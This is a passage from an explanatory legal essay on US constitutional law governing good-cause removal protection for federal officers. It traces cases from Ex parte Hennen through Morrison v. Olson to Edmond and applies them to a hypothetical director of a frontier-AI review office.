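# Good-cause removal protection for the officers of a US frontier-AI regulator

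## Federal officers and the power to fire them, up to 1958

Good-cause protection, also called for-cause protection, is a statutory rule that lets a federal officer's superior fire the officer only for serious reasons or reasons listed in the statute. The opposite is at-will removal, which requires no stated reason. Congress has written good-cause rules since the nineteenth century, for naval officers, railroad regulators and trade commissioners among others, and lawyers have argued for nearly as long about when the Constitution allows them. In the 2020s the argument extended to proposals for a federal frontier-AI regulator, which would oversee the most capable AI models and the companies that train them.

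Suppose that Congress has created an office to review frontier AI models before their release. A White House aide asks the office's director to clear one. She refuses because she thinks the safety evidence is too thin, and the next day the President fires her. If she serves at will, she has no legal claim, and her replacement can clear the model. A good-cause clause would give her grounds to sue. Under the traditional wording, the President may remove an officer only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and an honest refusal based on the evidence is hard to fit under any of these. It is less certain what she would win. Of the five leading Supreme Court cases up to 1958, four were claims for unpaid salary, and in two of those the officer died before the Court ruled. Much of the clause's value would come before any lawsuit, if it made the White House hesitate to fire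 her.

Whether Congress could give her such a clause came to depend on who had appointed her and on what her job consisted of.

### Officers and employees

The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the Constitution, governs how "Officers of the United States" are appointed. The Supreme Court now reads that phrase to mean people who hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority under federal law. *The Appointments Clause*, a Congressional Research Service guide updated in May 2026, lists making rules, enforcing them and presiding over adversarial hearings among the powers that count as significant. In 1879 the Court ruled that a doctor who examined pensioners for the government was not an officer because his work was not continuous. He worked only when the Commissioner of Pensions called on him, and he was paid per examination.

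Federal workers who do not meet that definition are employees. The clause does not apply to them, and civil service law protects their jobs. *The Removal Question* (2025), by Bamzai and Shane, two law professors on opposite sides of the removal debate, traces that law from the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced merit hiring and barred firing people over political contributions. President William McKinley added a "just cause" rule by executive order in 1897, and Congress enacted a similar one in 1912.

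Officers come in two ranks. A principal officer, such as the Secretary of Commerce, has no superior but the President and must be nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. An inferior officer works under the direction and supervision of a higher officer. "Inferior" refers only to rank, and an inferior officer can still have significant power. The Court has classed the federal prosecutor for a whole district as an inferior officer.

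By default, the President nominates inferior officers too, and the Senate confirms them. But Congress may pass a law giving the appointment, without Senate confirmation, to the President alone, a court of law, or the head of a department. Sometimes Congress keeps Senate confirmation even for a plainly subordinate post. Two officers of equal rank and identical duties can therefore be appointed by different people, and much of removal law depends on who made the appointment.

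### A gap in the text, and the vote of 1789

The Constitution has detailed rules for appointing officers but almost none for firing them. It provides for impeachment and lets federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour". Chief Justice William Howard Taft noted in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that the Constitutional Convention did not otherwise discuss removal.

Both sides have therefore had to argue from more general provisions. Supporters of presidential control start from Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in the President and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". They reason that a President who must answer for how subordinates carry out the law must be able to fire them. Supporters of congressional limits start from Article I, which lets Congress make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out federal powers. They reason that because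 Congress creates the office, defines its duties, sets its pay and can abolish it, Congress can also set the terms for removing its holder.

The First Congress had to deal with the Constitution's silence on removal within weeks, when it set up a Department of Foreign Affairs under a Secretary whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. Members held at least four opinions. Some thought that because the Senate shared in the appointment, it must also share in the removal. Alexander Hamilton had written the same in *The Federalist*, though he later changed his mind. A few thought officers could be removed only by impeachment. Others thought Congress could decide the matter because it had created the office. James Madison and his allies held that removal was part of the executive power and so belonged to the President alone.

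The House first voted 34 to 20 to keep words in the bill making the Secretary "removable from office by the President". Egbert Benson of New York, though he was on Madison's side, then objected that the words looked like a grant of power from Congress, which a later Congress could revoke. He proposed a clause on who should look after the department's papers "whenever the principal officer shall be removed from office by the President", which would treat the power as already existing. The House adopted Benson's clause by 30 to 18 and struck out the original words by 31 to 19. In the Senate the critical vote was a tie, and Vice President John Adams broke it in the President's favor.

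Lawyers call this the Decision of 1789, and they still disagree about what Congress decided. Taft saw "not the slightest doubt" that it was a declaration that the Constitution gives the President sole power to remove officers whom he appoints with the Senate's consent. Bamzai and Shane report that other scholars find the record ambiguous. The enacted clause presupposes that the President can remove the Secretary but does not identify the source of the power, so members could accept the text whether they thought the power came from Congress or from the Constitution. Bamzai, who favors a strong removal power, replies that Chief Justice John Marshall, Justice Joseph Story and Chancellor James Kent all later described the vote as a reading of the Constitution. Even on Taft's account, though, the exact question before the House was whether the President needed the Senate's consent to remove a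 department head, not which causes for removal to permit.

### Officers whom a court or a department head appoints

Duncan Hennen had been clerk of the federal district court in eastern Louisiana since 1834. In May 1838 a new judge, Philip Lawrence, replaced him with John Winthrop, a close friend of the judge. Lawrence's letter telling Hennen of the change said he had run the office "promptly, skilfully and uprightly". Both men then claimed to be the circuit court's clerk. The two judges sitting there disagreed about who held the office, and the court's business stopped. Hennen asked the Supreme Court to order his reinstatement.

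The Supreme Court ruled against Hennen in 1839, in *In the Matter of Duncan N. Hennen*, usually known as *Ex parte Hennen*. As a clerk, he was an inferior officer whose appointment Congress had given to the court he served, and neither the Constitution nor any statute fixed how long he served. He therefore held the post either for life or at somebody's pleasure. The justices would not believe that the Constitution meant inferior officers to serve for life, so they adopted a default rule that, "in the absence of all constitutional provision or statutory regulation", the power to remove goes with the power to appoint. Judge Lawrence could therefore remove Hennen, and the Court declined to look into the judge's motives.

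Congress can displace the default by statute. In the same opinion, the Court wrote that clerks in the executive departments hold office at the discretion of the department head who appoints them, and that "the president has certainly no power to remove" them. That remark counts against the strongest view of presidential control. Supporters of that view can cite another passage, in which the Court observed that early practice had placed the removal of Senate-confirmed officers in the President alone. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court treated that passage as an early reaffirmation of the Decision of 1789. Both remarks should be read with caution, because the Court needed neither to resolve a dispute over a court clerk.

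In a case nearly fifty years later, Congress had supplied a rule on removal. Perkins entered the Naval Academy in 1877 as a cadet engineer and graduated in 1881. In June 1883 the Secretary of the Navy told him the Navy had no vacancy for him and honorably discharged him with a year's sea pay. Perkins protested, refused the money and sued for his ordinary salary from the end of June to the start of September, which at $600 a year came to $100. He relied on a statute that barred the dismissal of naval officers in peacetime except by sentence of a court-martial. This is stricter than most good-cause clauses because it takes the judgment away from the officer's superior altogether.

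The government replied that a cadet engineer was not an officer, so the statute did not cover him and the Secretary could discharge him at will. It added that any such restriction infringed the executive's constitutional prerogative. The Court of Claims, which hears money claims against the United States, rejected both arguments, and the Supreme Court adopted the lower court's reasoning almost without comment in *United States v. Perkins* (1886).

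Under that reasoning, cadet engineers were inferior officers because Congress had by law given their appointment to the Secretary of the Navy. The Secretary had no constitutional right to appoint anybody; he held the power only because Congress had chosen him from the list in the Appointments Clause. He therefore had to follow the statute's terms "not only in making appointments but in all that is incident thereto". Since *Hennen*, removal had been an incident of appointment, so the power to place an appointment with a department head includes the power to "limit, restrict, and regulate the removal". Perkins was therefore still in the Navy, and the government owed him his $100.

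Under this holding, known as the Perkins rule, Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers whose appointment it gives to department heads. The opinion expressly leaves open whether Congress could do the same for officers whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The government had invoked the prerogative of the executive, but the Court addressed the Secretary's prerogative and did not separately discuss the President's. Lawyers now dispute how much weight to give such a brief opinion. Perkins would be the most helpful early case for the AI director if she were an inferior officer and Congress had let a department head, such as the Secretary of Commerce, appoint her.

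### Officers whom the Senate confirms

The director's position is harder if the Senate confirmed her. In 1867, Congress feared that President Andrew Johnson would obstruct Reconstruction and passed the Tenure of Office Act over his veto. The Act barred the President from removing most Senate-confirmed officers without the Senate's consent. Johnson removed his Secretary of War anyway, the House impeached him three days later, and he escaped conviction by one vote. Congress repealed the Act in 1887, but an 1876 law still required the President to get the Senate's consent to appoint or remove postmasters of the three higher classes.

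In July 1917 President Woodrow Wilson, with the Senate's consent, appointed Frank Myers postmaster of the first class in Portland, Oregon, for a four-year term. In January 1920 the administration demanded his resignation. He refused, and on February 2 the Postmaster General removed him on the President's direction, without asking the Senate. Myers kept protesting, took no other work and sued for $8,838.71 in salary.

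In *Myers*, the Supreme Court held that the requirement of Senate consent to removal was unconstitutional. Taft, a former President, wrote the opinion. He argued that the President must rely on subordinates to execute the laws, so the executive power must include choosing them and removing "those for whom he cannot continue to be responsible". He considered the Senate's vote on appointments an exception to that power, to be read narrowly. He also argued that a Senate veto over removals would hamper the President more than one over appointments. A President whose nominee is rejected can usually choose from many others, but one who cannot remove an officer must keep working through someone he distrusts, whose failings he knows better than the Senate does.

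Myers's side argued that, as a postmaster, he was an inferior officer, and that *Perkins* should cover him because the Constitution gives Congress special authority over inferior officers. Taft did not dispute his rank, but answered that Congress had authority over removal only if it first gave the appointment to someone other than the President acting with the Senate. The Postmaster General had appointed all postmasters for forty years or more before Congress chose to require Senate consent for the more important ones. While Congress kept that arrangement, Taft reasoned, it had no power over their removal, but it could protect them by returning the appointment to the Postmaster General. Taft left undecided whether Congress could restrict removal where the President alone appoints an inferior officer, though he hinted that the answer might be no.

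The appointment route can matter as much as the rank. A cadet engineer kept his post because a Secretary had appointed him under a protective statute, while a postmaster lost his even though he was, at least arguably, also an inferior officer. Senate confirmation marks an office as important, yet under *Myers*, oddly, Congress had the least power to protect the officers it took the most care in selecting. Taft defended this by arguing that when Congress calls for a presidential appointment, it has itself classed the office as one for the President's direct supervision.

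Three justices dissented. Oliver Wendell Holmes called the arguments from executive power "spider's webs inadequate to control the dominant facts". He reasoned that because Congress had created the office, could abolish it at any time and could give someone else the power to fill it, Congress could also protect the person in it from removal. James McReynolds listed officers whom, on Taft's reasoning, the President could now fire at will whatever their statutes provided, including members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Trade Commission.

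Those commissions raised the question of whether Congress could limit the President's grounds for removing an officer, which the postmaster's case had not. The 1876 law gave the Senate part of the removal decision. Since creating the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, Congress had more often let the President alone decide on removal, but only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Someone who objects to senators vetoing a firing could still accept Congress requiring a reason for it. Taft's opinion nonetheless contained broad language, including a passage to the effect that the President could remove even officials who decide individual cases after a hearing, and many lawyers took it literally.

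Franklin Roosevelt acted on that understanding when he removed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a five-member body that policed unfair competition. Herbert Hoover had nominated Humphrey to a second term, which ran to September 1938. In July 1933 Roosevelt asked him to resign, without criticizing his work, saying that the administration's aims would go better with "personnel of my own selection". He was franker in a second letter: "I do not feel that your mind and my mind go along together" on the Commission's policies. Humphrey refused to resign, and Roosevelt removed him on October 7. Until his death the following February, Humphrey insisted that he was still a commissioner. His executor sued for his unpaid salary, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

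The justices first had to decide whether the statute protected Humphrey at all. It provided that the President "may" remove a commissioner for the three familiar causes, but did not expressly rule out others. In 1903 the Court had read the same words, in a law on customs appraisers, to allow removal for other reasons. Justice George Sutherland distinguished that case because the appraisers had no fixed term, so treating the list of causes as complete would have given them their jobs for life. FTC commissioners served seven years, and he concluded that a fixed term together with a list of causes was enough to show that Congress meant the list to be complete.

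Sutherland's constitutional argument kept independent commissions in existence for the next ninety years. He confined *Myers* to "purely executive officers", such as postmasters, and disapproved anything Taft had written beyond that. The FTC's work, he wrote, was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". Quasi-legislative work meant filling in the details of a standard that Congress had enacted in general words, in this case the ban on "unfair methods of competition", and investigating companies so as to report to Congress and recommend new laws. Quasi-judicial work resembled a court's. The Commission issued a complaint, heard the company's defense, found the facts and could order the company to stop. In antitrust suits, a court could also ask it to draft a decree. In Sutherland's view, an officer doing such work assisted Congress and the courts and exercised no part of the President's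 constitutional power. Congress could therefore insist on independence, which required secure tenure because a person who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon" to resist that other's will.

Solicitor General Stanley Reed had argued the President's case well. He pointed out that the regular departments also reported to Congress and decided cases after hearings, on immigration, customs duties, pensions and public land, yet under *Myers* the President could fire their heads at will. If such work did not make a Cabinet secretary independent, it was hard to see why it should make a commissioner independent. Reed also argued that faithfully executing a new kind of law may take more than honesty and ordinary competence. It may take "wholehearted sympathy with the purposes and policy of the law", and the President should be free to judge who has it. That argument would apply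 with some force to a regulator of a technology as new as AI.

Sutherland did not directly answer the list of departments. He pointed instead to the consequences of Reed's position, which Reed admitted would also allow at-will removal of members of the Interstate Commerce Commission and even judges of the Court of Claims. Sutherland also relied on Congress's purpose. The FTC had replaced the Bureau of Corporations, an investigating office inside the Department of Commerce, and the Senate committee behind the bill had counted independence as one of the new body's advantages over the Bureau. Humphrey's counsel went further and said presidential control had made the Bureau ineffective. No justice dissented, and McReynolds, who had dissented in *Myers*, agreed with the result. The ruling stood until 2026, when the Supreme Court overruled whatever remained of it.

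Sutherland admitted that his test left "a field of doubt" between the postmaster and the trade commissioner, which he reserved for later cases. One such case arose in the 1950s over the War Claims Commission, which Congress had created in 1948 to compensate internees, prisoners of war and religious organizations for injuries and losses at enemy hands in the Second World War. Its three members were to "adjudicate according to law", and no court or other body could review their decisions. Harry Truman appointed Wiener to the Commission in 1950, with the Senate's consent. Dwight Eisenhower removed him in December 1953, explaining that he wanted the work completed "with personnel of my own selection", the same words Roosevelt had used. The Commission ceased to exist the following July, and Wiener sued for his pay for the months in between.

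Unlike Humphrey's statute, Wiener's had no clause on removal. Under the default rule in *Hennen*, that might have defeated his claim. But in the Supreme Court's *Wiener v. United States* (1958), Justice Felix Frankfurter inferred the protection from the nature of the work. The House had wanted to give a narrower set of claims to the Federal Security Administrator, an official under the President's control. The Senate rewrote the bill to create a commission that would weigh evidence and apply law, as a court would. Frankfurter wrote that the President admittedly could not tell the commissioners how to decide a particular claim. He thought it even clearer that Congress did not want them to work under the threat of removal by a President who merely preferred his own people.

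*Wiener* extended removal protection for Senate-confirmed officers further than any earlier case, but only for a body that did nothing except judge claims. The AI director might rely on it if her only job were to hear evidence on a model and rule on its release. If she also inspected companies and took them to court, her case would fall within the "field of doubt" that Sutherland had left open.

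## How Morrison v. Olson upheld protection for a prosecutor in 1988

In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court voted seven to one to uphold good-cause protection for a criminal prosecutor who held an unusual office, which Congress had designed for investigating the President's own circle. Under the categories of *Humphrey's Executor*, a prosecutor should have been among the easiest officers for a President to fire. Prosecutors do not judge claims or fill in the details of statutes, and nearly everyone agrees that investigating and charging crimes is executive work.

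### The independent counsel

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, who was seeking tapes of White House conversations. Richardson refused and resigned, as did William Ruckelshaus, who was next in line. Solicitor General Robert Bork then fired Cox. According to Teaching American History's edition of *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the episode showed that only impeachment could hold senior officials to account if the executive branch would not investigate itself.

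Congress responded with the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, which let a court appoint a prosecutor from outside the government. Congress renewed that part of the act with changes in 1982 and again in the Independent Counsel Reauthorization Act of 1987. The justices read the 1987 version.

The law covered the President, the Vice President, Cabinet members, senior White House and Justice Department officials, the heads of the CIA and the IRS, and the top officers of the President's campaign. When the Attorney General received information that one of them might have committed a federal crime, he had fifteen days to decide whether it was specific and came from a credible source. If it met both conditions, or if he could not tell, he had to open a preliminary investigation, which could last up to 90 days, with one possible 60-day extension. During the investigation, he could not convene a grand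 jury, issue subpoenas, plea bargain or grant immunity. He could close the matter for lack of criminal intent only if he had clear and convincing evidence that the suspect lacked it.

If the Attorney General found "no reasonable grounds to believe that further investigation is warranted", he notified the Special Division and the matter ended. This court consisted of three federal judges whom the Chief Justice picked for two-year terms. If the Attorney General did find reasonable grounds, or let the deadline pass, he had to apply to the court for an independent counsel. The court then chose someone who did not already hold federal office and defined what that person could investigate. Either chamber's Judiciary Committee, or a majority of either party's members on it, could also ask the Attorney General in writing to apply. He had to answer with reasons within thirty days but did not have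 to agree.

Within her assigned matter, the counsel had almost all the powers of the Attorney General, but she could not approve wiretaps. She could run grand juries, obtain tax returns, seek immunity for witnesses, contest claims of privilege or national security in court, sign indictments and take appeals. The Justice Department had to suspend its own work on the matter, help her if she asked, and pay her costs. She had to follow the department's established policies on criminal enforcement, "except where not possible".

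Under section 596 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, Morrison could be removed other than by impeachment only by the Attorney General's "personal action", and only for "good cause, physical disability, mental incapacity" or another condition that substantially impaired her work. The Attorney General then had to report his findings and grounds to the Special Division and both Judiciary Committees. She could challenge her removal in the federal district court in Washington, which could reinstate her. Reinstatement mattered because an award of salary alone would have left someone else in charge of the investigation.

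### The investigation of Theodore Olson

The case began in 1982, when two House subcommittees subpoenaed files on the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement of the Superfund law on toxic waste. On the Justice Department's advice, President Ronald Reagan ordered the agency's Administrator to withhold some of them, and the House voted to hold the Administrator in contempt. The two sides settled on limited access in March 1983. That month Theodore Olson, who ran the Justice Department office that gives the President legal advice, testified to a House subcommittee about the dispute. A House committee then spent two and a half years on an inquiry and produced a 3,000-page report suggesting that Olson had testified falsely and that two other senior officials had wrongfully withheld documents.

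The Justice Department's Public Integrity Section recommended an independent counsel for all three. Attorney General Edwin Meese applied for one only for Olson, because he had concluded that the other two lacked criminal intent. The Special Division appointed James McKay in April 1986 and, after he resigned, Alexia Morrison in May. She later asked for authority to investigate the other two. Meese refused, and the Special Division ruled that it could not overrule him, but that her existing mandate let her investigate whether Olson had conspired with them. When a grand jury subpoenaed all three at her request, they challenged the law's constitutionality. The district court upheld the law and found them in contempt, but a divided court of appeals struck it down.

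Reagan signed the law's renewal in December 1987 while his lawyers were arguing in court that it was unconstitutional. He said he did not want public confidence in government to erode while the judges were deciding. The Federal Judicial Center's *Morrison v. Olson* (2020), a short history of the case, calls the administration's refusal to defend the statute unusual. Morrison argued her own case in the Supreme Court and won on June 29, 1988. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority, Antonin Scalia dissented alone, and Anthony Kennedy, who had just joined the Court, took no part.

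Unlike in the cases from *Hennen* to *Wiener*, nobody had tried to fire the officer, Morrison. The people she was investigating challenged her authority in order to escape her subpoenas. The Court therefore had no firing, stated reason or disobeyed order to consider when it assessed the good-cause clause, which partly explains why it said so little about what the clause meant.

### Morrison's rank

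If Morrison was a principal officer, the law was invalid, because a court had appointed her. Rehnquist declined to say exactly where the line between principal and inferior officers runs, but he thought Morrison was clearly an inferior officer and gave four reasons.

The Attorney General could remove the independent counsel, which suggested that she was "to some degree" inferior to him, even if her independence meant that she was not his subordinate in the ordinary sense. Her duties were limited to investigating and prosecuting; she made no policy for the government and administered nothing except her own office. Her jurisdiction covered only certain crimes by certain officials, and only those matters the Special Division had assigned her. Her tenure had no fixed end date, but it was limited because she had a single task and her office would end when she finished it. Rehnquist found these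 factors together sufficient to make her an inferior officer, but he did not weigh them against one another or say whether an officer could lack one and still be inferior.

Olson's side argued as a fallback that Congress could not place the appointment of an executive officer outside the executive branch. *Morrison* rejects this because the Appointments Clause lets Congress choose among the permitted appointers "as they think proper". Rehnquist did recognize that Congress could not give a court an appointment incongruous with its normal work. He saw no incongruity here because judges know a good deal about prosecutors. In a footnote, he contrasted this with appointments to the Department of Agriculture or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, since judges have no special knowledge of those agencies' fields.

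Congress designed the law to address the conflict of interest that arises when the executive branch must investigate its own high-ranking officers. Rehnquist reasoned that if Congress was going to take the appointment away from the executive, the judiciary was the most logical place to put it. To keep the judges of the Special Division neutral, the law barred them from cases involving a counsel they had appointed. Rehnquist also read their remaining powers narrowly, as letting them neither supervise a counsel's work nor close her office except to remove her from the payroll if she had finished but would not leave.

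### The test for limits on removal

Morrison's rank as an inferior officer did not settle whether Congress could protect her from removal, because the *Perkins* rule covers inferior officers whom department heads appoint, and a court had appointed her. The majority could have only extended *Perkins* to court appointments, as Scalia pointed out. Instead, it reconsidered the basis of removal law more generally.

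Rehnquist first distinguished the case from *Myers*, in which the Senate had claimed a vote on removals, and from *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which held that Congress cannot keep for itself the power to remove an officer who executes the laws, except by impeachment. The independent-counsel law gave Congress no such role. It left the decision to the Attorney General and required only that he have good cause, which in Rehnquist's view made the case more like *Humphrey's Executor* and *Wiener*.

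Olson replied that Humphrey and Wiener had done quasi-legislative or quasi-judicial work, whereas a prosecutor was "purely executive" and so came under *Myers*. Rehnquist admitted that the Court had relied on those labels, but said its "present considered view" was that they could not decide the outcome. He read the earlier decisions as meant to stop Congress from interfering with the President's executive power and his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Under the *Morrison* test, "the real question" is whether the restrictions "impede the President's ability to perform his constitutional duty", and a court should look at the officer's functions with that in mind. Rehnquist added that *Myers* had been right to suggest that the President must be able to fire some purely executive officials at will, but he did not say which ones.

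Morrison's functions were plainly executive, and Rehnquist accepted that she had considerable discretion. But she was an inferior officer with a narrow mandate, a temporary job and no policymaking role. The majority did not see why the President's need to control such an officer was "so central to the functioning of the Executive Branch" that he must be able to fire her at will. Rehnquist compared her to the commissioners of the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, who had good-cause protection even though their agencies could bring civil enforcement cases. He also stressed that the President could still have a counsel removed for good cause through the Attorney General. Rehnquist thought this left "ample authority" to ensure that she did her job competently and complied with the statute.

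Rehnquist added that Congress had considered the limit on removal essential to the independence of the office. The removal analysis refers to the conflict-of-interest argument only in this indirect way. He had spelled it out earlier to explain why a court could appoint the prosecutor. The argument supports removal protection equally well, because a prosecutor is hardly independent of officials whose colleagues can fire her at will. But Rehnquist did not say whether good-cause protection for an executive officer always needs such a justification, so his wording can support either extending the decision to other officers or confining it to prosecutors like Morrison.

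The majority then considered whether the law as a whole took too much control from the President. Rehnquist conceded that it took some. The Attorney General could not choose the counsel, did not set her jurisdiction and could not fire her freely. On the other side he counted the controls that remained:

- No court could appoint a counsel unless the Attorney General asked for one, and no court could review a decision not to ask.
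- The Special Division had to base her jurisdiction on the facts that the Attorney General submitted.
- She had to follow Justice Department policy wherever possible.
- The Attorney General could remove her for good cause, which Rehnquist considered the most important control.

Congress had also gained little power. It received reports and could question the counsel, as it can with most of the government, but it did not supervise her. The majority concluded that the executive branch had enough control over the counsel for the President to perform his constitutional duties.

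The Court's reasoning on rank overlaps with its reasoning on removal. It classed Morrison as an inferior officer partly because the Attorney General could remove her, and that rank then helped to justify limiting his power to do so. Her narrow duties and temporary office also supported both conclusions, so the reasoning is not quite circular. An officer with a broad and permanent mandate would have a weaker case on both questions.

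### What counts as good cause

The more reasons for removal "good cause" included, the more control the President kept and the less protection the counsel had. Rehnquist wrote that the Court did not need to decide exactly what the term covered, but he cited the congressional conference report on the 1987 renewal, which said that misconduct counted. Incompetence and violations of the Act presumably counted too, since he relied on the Attorney General's ability to police both.

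Two of Rehnquist's footnotes compare the counsel with the commissioners of independent agencies. The 1982 amendments included the "good cause" wording. Rudolph Giuliani, then a senior Justice Department official, testified at a hearing on them that this wording would make the counsel "no more independent" than those commissioners. Under the 1987 conference report, courts were also to review a counsel's removal by the standards in existing case law on other officials with good-cause protection. Rehnquist saw no constitutional problem with such review, which would only hold the Attorney General to the terms Congress had set.

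There was little case law on what counted as good cause, because neither *Humphrey's Executor* nor *Wiener* had required the Court to decide whether a particular failing was serious enough to justify removal.

The most important question Rehnquist left open is whether disobeying an order is good cause for removal. Suppose the Attorney General had ordered Morrison to drop a charge because he thought it unwise, and she had refused. Rehnquist's emphasis on competence and compliance with the Act suggests that her refusal would not have been good cause, as does the counsel's statutory "independent authority". The case against her would have been stronger if she had ignored a written department policy that she could have followed, because that would have violated the Act. An order about one case is harder to classify, and the AI director would face the same uncertainty if told to clear one model.

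### Scalia's dissent

Scalia thought the case was easy. He read Article II as giving the President all of the executive power, so a court had to ask only whether criminal investigation and prosecution are purely executive, and whether the law deprived the President of exclusive control over them. In his view, the majority had more or less conceded both points, so the law was invalid. He thought judges had no business deciding how much of the executive power a President needs.

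Scalia supported this by applying the majority's reasoning to the other branches. He argued that if Congress gave up full control over a minor area of legislation, the justices would not ask whether that area was central to lawmaking. Nor would they let judges outside the constitutional judiciary exercise a little judicial power just because regular courts could correct their clear errors, which he considered a fair equivalent of removal for cause. The majority said the Court had never required the three branches to "operate with absolute independence". Scalia answered that once the Court departs from the text, it needs a standard for how much loss of presidential control is too much, and that without one, nobody could predict from the opinion how the next case would come out. This is probably his most effective criticism, because the majority's reasons for accepting Morrison's protection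 rested on so many features of her office that a legislator designing a different one would learn little from them.

Scalia also thought that the majority had exaggerated the President's remaining control over the counsel. He wrote that calling good-cause removal a form of presidential control was "somewhat like referring to shackles as an effective means of locomotion". In his view, the duty to follow department policy meant little, because it had an exception and few prosecution policies are absolute. Prosecutors constantly weigh practical and political consequences. One independent counsel had recently strained relations with Canada by subpoenaing its former ambassador. Prosecutors may also have to decide whether a conviction is worth revealing national secrets, and the Act took that decision from the President and gave it to the counsel.

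Scalia argued that the Attorney General had almost no freedom in practice to decline to ask for a counsel. To refuse, the Attorney General had to find no reasonable grounds even for further investigation, after an inquiry in which he could not issue a subpoena. He then had to explain himself to a hostile committee that might be considering impeachment. With a 3,000-page report on Olson in front of him, Meese had little choice. But the facts also partly support the majority's view. Meese refused to seek a counsel for the other two officials, against his own department's recommendation, and neither Morrison nor the Special Division could overrule him.

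Scalia thought the law would fail even if balancing were the right method. Olson had advised the President in a dispute with Congress, and Congress had responded by triggering a criminal investigation of him. Scalia thought this would make future advisers more timid and give political opponents the chance to portray an administration as criminal. He counted nine highly publicized investigations in the law's first ten years. Between May 1986 and August 1987, four counsels spent almost $5 million, about a tenth of the annual budget of the Justice Department's Criminal Division.

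Scalia was also concerned about the people under investigation. An independent counsel begins with a named person and hires lawyers who are willing to leave their careers to pursue that person. He quoted Robert Jackson, Roosevelt's Attorney General, on the danger of "picking the man and then searching the law books" for an offense. An ordinary prosecutor can also be vindictive, but voters can then blame the President. If the judges of the Special Division picked a partisan, nobody could hold them accountable, because they had life tenure. Scalia answered the objection that a President might protect his friends by saying that any exclusive power can be abused. Congress, for example, can exempt itself from the laws it passes for everyone else.

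Justice Scalia argued in dissent that "inferior" means subordinate, and that Morrison was subordinate to nobody. He did not see how being harder to fire than most principal officers helped show that she was an inferior one. He thought her small jurisdiction proved little, because the ambassador to a country as small as Luxembourg is still a principal officer. He also noted that she had already served for more than two years, as long as many Cabinet members.

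Rehnquist wrote that the dissent would require every officer with any executive power to serve at the President's pleasure, which would contradict *Perkins*. Scalia denied holding that view in his fourth footnote. He wrote that the President must control all exercises of executive power and therefore must be free to remove principal officers. In his view, a true inferior officer works under a principal officer whom the President can fire at will, and Congress may give that subordinate good-cause protection, at least if the President or a principal officer made the appointment. But Scalia assumed that good cause would include "the failure to accept supervision". Congress could therefore protect a subordinate from being fired for her party membership, for example, but not for refusing a superior's lawful instruction, which Congress had wanted Morrison to be free to do.

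### From broad support to the lapse of 1999

According to the Federal Judicial Center, President Jimmy Carter and the Justice Department both expressed approval of the independent-counsel provisions before Congress passed them. In his 1987 signing statement, however, Reagan maintained that the department had repeatedly raised constitutional concerns in the years before enactment. When *Morrison* reached the Supreme Court, the American Bar Association and the public-interest groups Common Cause and Public Citizen filed briefs supporting Morrison. Three former Attorneys General from the last three administrations filed a brief against the law.

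Criticism had intensified during the Iran-Contra affair in Reagan's second term. An independent counsel charged several officials for their part in weapons sales meant to free hostages and fund a foreign militia, and many officials complained that he was targeting them unfairly. Morrison ended her own investigation without charges, concluding that Olson's testimony had been "misleading" but not criminal, and he went on to become Solicitor General. Her decision is some evidence against the fear that a counsel with one suspect will always find a crime, though critics could answer that Olson had first spent more than two years under criminal investigation.

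The 1987 law had a five-year limit, and Congress brought the office back in June 1994 with some changes. One change required the Special Division to consider whether to close a counsel's office after two years, again two years later, and every year after that (Justia, *2012 US Code*, 2012).

The Democrats' experience was with Kenneth Starr, who first investigated the Arkansas real estate dealings of President Bill Clinton and Hillary Clinton. Over several years his inquiry expanded to include the President's marital infidelity and allegations that he had lied under oath. The House impeached Clinton and the Senate acquitted him. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the investigation's length and cost turned members of both parties against independent counsels, and in 1999 Congress declined to renew the law. The Justice Department has since used outside counsel to investigate senior officials,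 without the special court or the Act's good-cause clause.

Congress let the office lapse for policy reasons. No court had struck it down, so the Morrison test remained precedent. Some senators tried to revive the office in 2003. The statement on their bill in the Congressional Record (2003) acknowledged complaints about "runaway prosecutors" and proposed limiting investigations to two years unless the Special Division extended them. The bill was also meant to close a loophole in the duty to follow Justice Department policy, a duty Scalia had called an empty promise.

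By then Scalia's reputation on the subject had risen considerably. Anastasia Boden, in *The lone wolf*, describes his dissent as one of the great "I told you so" moments in Supreme Court history. His warnings about how independent counsels would behave do seem more convincing after Starr's investigation than they did in 1988, but they are weaker evidence against good-cause protection in general. The complaints that ended the law were about the length and cost of investigations, and much of both came from giving a prosecutor a single set of suspects, no fixed end date and a department that had to pay the bills.

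## How the Supreme Court narrowed Morrison between 1997 and 2025

Between 1997 and 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed *Morrison* without overruling either of its holdings, that the independent counsel was an inferior officer and that Congress could protect her from removal. The Court adopted a different test for who counts as an inferior officer, which Alexia Morrison might have failed, and it came to treat her protection as an exception to a general rule of presidential control.

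### Supervision as the test of rank

Antonin Scalia, the lone dissenter in *Morrison*, wrote the opinion that changed its test for inferior officers, *Edmond v. United States* (1997). The case concerned six court-martial convictions affirmed by the Coast Guard Court of Criminal Appeals, an executive-branch court. The Secretary of Transportation had appointed two of its judges, both civilians. The defendants argued that these judges were principal officers, whom a Secretary could not appoint.

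They had a respectable case under Rehnquist's factors. Scalia conceded that the judges' jobs were not limited in tenure or jurisdiction as Morrison's had been. The judges reviewed the most serious court-martial sentences, including death, and unlike most appeal judges they could weigh the evidence afresh. Scalia answered that other inferior officers also had significant authority. If an officer were inferior merely because somebody else had greater responsibilities, he wrote, the Constitution might have used the phrase "lesser officer".

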